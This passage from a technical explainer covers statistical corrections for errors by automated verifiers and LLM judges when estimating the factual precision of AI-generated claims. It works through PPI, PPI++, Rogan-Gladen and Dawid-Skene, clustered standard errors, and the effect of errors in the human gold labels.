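estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (verifier's score on all claims − verifier's score on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the verifier's scores. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a poor verifier gets little weight.

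To compare the methods, suppose the sample contains 200 claims with these labels:

| | People find support | People find no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 148 | 10 | 158 |
| Verifier rejects | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The verifier's sensitivity is 148/166, or 0.89, and its specificity is 24/34, or 0.71. The next table shows each method's estimate, and its standard error if the claims are independent and the verifier has labelled a very large number of them.

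| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.85 | 0.040 |
| PPI | 0.84 | 0.026 |
| PPI++ | 0.84 | 0.022 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than using the human labels alone. PPI does barely better than the human labels alone, because people and the verifier disagree on 28 of the 200 claims. PPI++ gives the verifier a weight of about 0.5, which makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 290 human labels alone.

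### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds generally for yes-or-no labels. In large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the verifier is perfect, and no standard method has lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Evaluators who can have people check a random sample of each system's claims should therefore use PPI++.

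Another test of the methods used real votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a tenth of the data. The 90 percent intervals for how often people preferred one model were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

But the judges don't seem to have helped much. The sample contained only 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models, and the usual formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from that many votes alone. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added little information.

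Rogan-Gladen is preferable when the human labels come from texts with a different precision. Suppose the labels come from an earlier system whose precision was 0.60. The verifier from the first example would have accepted 66 percent of that system's claims, so PPI would subtract the difference of 0.06. This would lower system A's observed 0.80 to 0.74, further from the true 0.83. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.83, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many claims are supported. Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations where the true accuracy was 0.5 and the accuracy of the human-labelled sample ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. The advantage disappears if the verifier's error rates have changed too, as they did between Gemma and Qwen.

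With a very weak judge, even the best correction may not be good enough. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ at least found that Gemma was better, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

Sometimes people should check the claims themselves. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 combinations of judge and model. A Rogan-Gladen correction needed fewer human labels than a direct estimate of accuracy in only six combinations. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking a sample of the answers by hand. PPI++ avoids most of this extra labeling because it can give a poor judge almost no weight.

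The PPI formulas above need a random sample of claims. An evaluator who instead checks 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims has to weight the results by how common each verdict is, using the simpler correction from the VeriScore example. Uneven sampling can also make the estimate less accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when they sampled the same number of answers from each group and 2.5 points when they sampled more from larger groups.

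### Several checkers and no gold labels

An evaluator who has several verifiers but no human labels can estimate the verifiers' error rates from their disagreements. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979. It assumes that each claim has a hidden true label and that each verifier has its own sensitivity and specificity. With more than two labels, a table for each verifier replaces these two rates and shows how often the verifier gives each label to claims with a given true label.

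Fitting usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each claim as correct. The program estimates every verifier's error rates against those labels, then uses the rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is supported. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. The probability for one claim is:

P(supported) = θS / (θS + (1 − θ)U)

Here S is the probability of getting this set of verdicts on a supported claim, and U is the probability of getting it on an unsupported one.

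Suppose θ is 0.8. One verifier labels 95 percent of supported claims and 90 percent of unsupported claims correctly, and two weaker ones each label 90 percent of supported claims and 50 percent of unsupported claims correctly. If the strong verifier rejects a claim that the other two accept, S is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.041, and U is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225. The probability that the claim is supported is then 0.42, so the model's label matches the strong verifier's rather than the majority's.

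The method needs at least three verifiers. With two, the verdicts provide only three independent frequencies, which are too few to estimate five unknowns (precision and two error rates per verifier). Three verifiers provide seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to test the model's assumptions.

The most doubtful assumption, stated explicitly in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), is that verifiers err independently once the true label is fixed. If two of three verifiers use the same search engine and make the same mistakes, the model will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and attribute any disagreement to the third verifier's errors. Kohli's panel of nine judges was only about as informative as two independent ones, which suggests that this is a serious problem with language models.

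The model also fits just as well if "supported" and "unsupported" swap places throughout. Analysts usually choose the version that agrees with the majority vote, which fails if most verifiers are worse than chance.

Correction is also more complicated when claims can be partly supported, or when some are harder to check than others. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid-Skene is the wrong model if the underlying quality is continuous, as it might be for partly supported claims. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) adds a difficulty value for each item. On six sets of crowd labels with known answers, its models were more stable than most alternatives, though not the best on every set.

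Even a few human labels help, because they show which inferred label means true and which means false, and whether the verifiers share errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that using them to calibrate all the judges usually works better than using them to pick the most accurate few. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) describes a Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene that starts with a range of plausible values for each judge's sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator could base those ranges on a small human audit.

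### Claims from the same text

The standard errors so far assume that claims are independent, but claims from one text tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography may be wrong. The formula for Kohli's judges applies here too. With k claims per text and a correlation of ρ between them, N claims are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

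For example, 100 texts of 30 claims with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 3,000 / 3.9, or about 770, independent claims. At a precision of 0.80, the standard error rises from √(0.16/3,000), or 0.007, to √(0.16/770), or 0.014. Splitting the texts into smaller claims can't raise the equivalent number above 1,000 if the correlation stays at 0.1.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this without a separate estimate of ρ:

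standard error = √(sum over texts of (sum of the text's deviations)²) / N

A claim's deviation is its score, 1 or 0, minus the overall precision. On a reading test with many questions about the same passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. If a measure averages the precision of each text, as FActScore does, an evaluator can treat each text as one observation. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the text scores divided by the square root of the number of texts.

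When two systems answer the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each prompt, because both systems tend to do worse on hard ones. Suppose A and B each write 100 texts of 30 claims. The standard error of their observed six-point gap is about 0.021 if the texts are unrelated, but 0.015 if the systems' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Correcting for the verifier's errors doesn't make the gap easier to detect. If the error rates are known and the same for both systems, the Rogan-Gladen correction divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.6.

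Miller also gives a formula for planning the size of a comparison. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 percent level, the number of prompts needed is about:

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences)² / δ²

The standard deviation in this example is about 0.15, so detecting a three-point difference in the verifier's scores would take about 200 prompts, and detecting a six-point difference would take about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that in small studies even clustered standard errors can give misleading intervals, and uses a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

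Human-checked claims are dependent too. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) tested PPI++ on television news data in which face recognition software identified politicians on screen. The ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 60 percent of the time. Intervals from their version, which allows for dependence even when people checked only some of the items in a cluster, could do so 95 percent of the time.

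This affects how evaluators should spread an audit across texts. If the verifier's errors also have a correlation of 0.1 within a text, 200 checked claims give as much information as about 180 independent ones when they come from 100 texts, two from each, but only about 105 when they come from 20 texts, ten from each. However, checking ten claims about one bridge against the same local history is quicker than finding a new source for every two claims, so auditing fewer texts may still give more information per hour.

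### The texts tested and the texts that matter

A standard error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions the test could have included. An evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot will describe other bridges needs generalised accuracy, which is less certain because another set of prompts might have been easier or harder. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

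Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, a family that is closely related to the Rasch model. Applied to claims, a simple version would be:

log(P(supported) / P(unsupported)) = quality of the system + ease of the prompt

The statistical model treats the prompts as a random sample and estimates how much they vary in difficulty. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages, but it required more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which shows whether an evaluator would gain more from new prompts or from repeated answers. If the data are a verifier's verdicts, the model estimates how often the verifier accepts claims and doesn't by itself correct the verifier's mistakes.

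NIST also suggests using estimated question difficulty to find faulty questions. An evaluator could similarly recheck the gold label of any claim that nearly every good verifier gets "wrong".

### When the gold labels are wrong

Every correction based on human labels treats those labels as correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) objects that people disagree and have biases, such as deferring to apparent authority. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have an agreed way to settle disagreements, but the answer they settle on can still be wrong.

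Suppose people recognise every supported claim but mark 30 percent of unsupported ones as supported, which is within the range for the specialists in the DeepFact study. If a system's true precision is 0.80, they will estimate it as 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.86. A perfect verifier would give 0.80, and PPI would wrongly raise this to 0.86. Rogan-Gladen would do the same, because the verifier would seem to have rejected 7 percent of the claims that people marked as supported.

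These errors also shrink differences between systems. True precisions of 0.80 and 0.70 would be measured as 0.86 and 0.79. If people miss the same false claims as the verifier, the audit will overestimate the verifier's accuracy and won't reveal the problem.

An evaluator who knows the human checkers' error rates can correct their score with the Rogan-Gladen formula. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.7, the human score of 0.86 becomes 0.56 / 0.70, or 0.80. The evaluator can estimate the error rates by hiding test claims among the real ones, but only if the errors in the test claims are about as hard to spot as real errors. If the rates are uncertain, the evaluator can report a range. If checkers accept every supported claim but miss between 10 and 30 percent of unsupported ones, a human score of 0.86 means a true precision between 0.80 and 0.84, before allowing for sampling error.

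Another option is to include people in a Dawid-Skene model as fallible checkers alongside the verifiers. This avoids treating human labels as perfect, but it still assumes that people and verifiers make independent mistakes.

Some claims have no single correct label. The fact-checkers in the NewsBench study often disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, and evaluators cannot use an error rate to decide what a phrase like "most states" means. An evaluator can instead calculate the score twice, counting disputed claims first as unsupported and then as supported. If two people check 200 claims and agree that 150 are supported and 24 are not, the other 26 are disputed, and the human score is between 0.75 and 0.88. A comparison between two systems is more convincing if the same system scores higher in both calculations.
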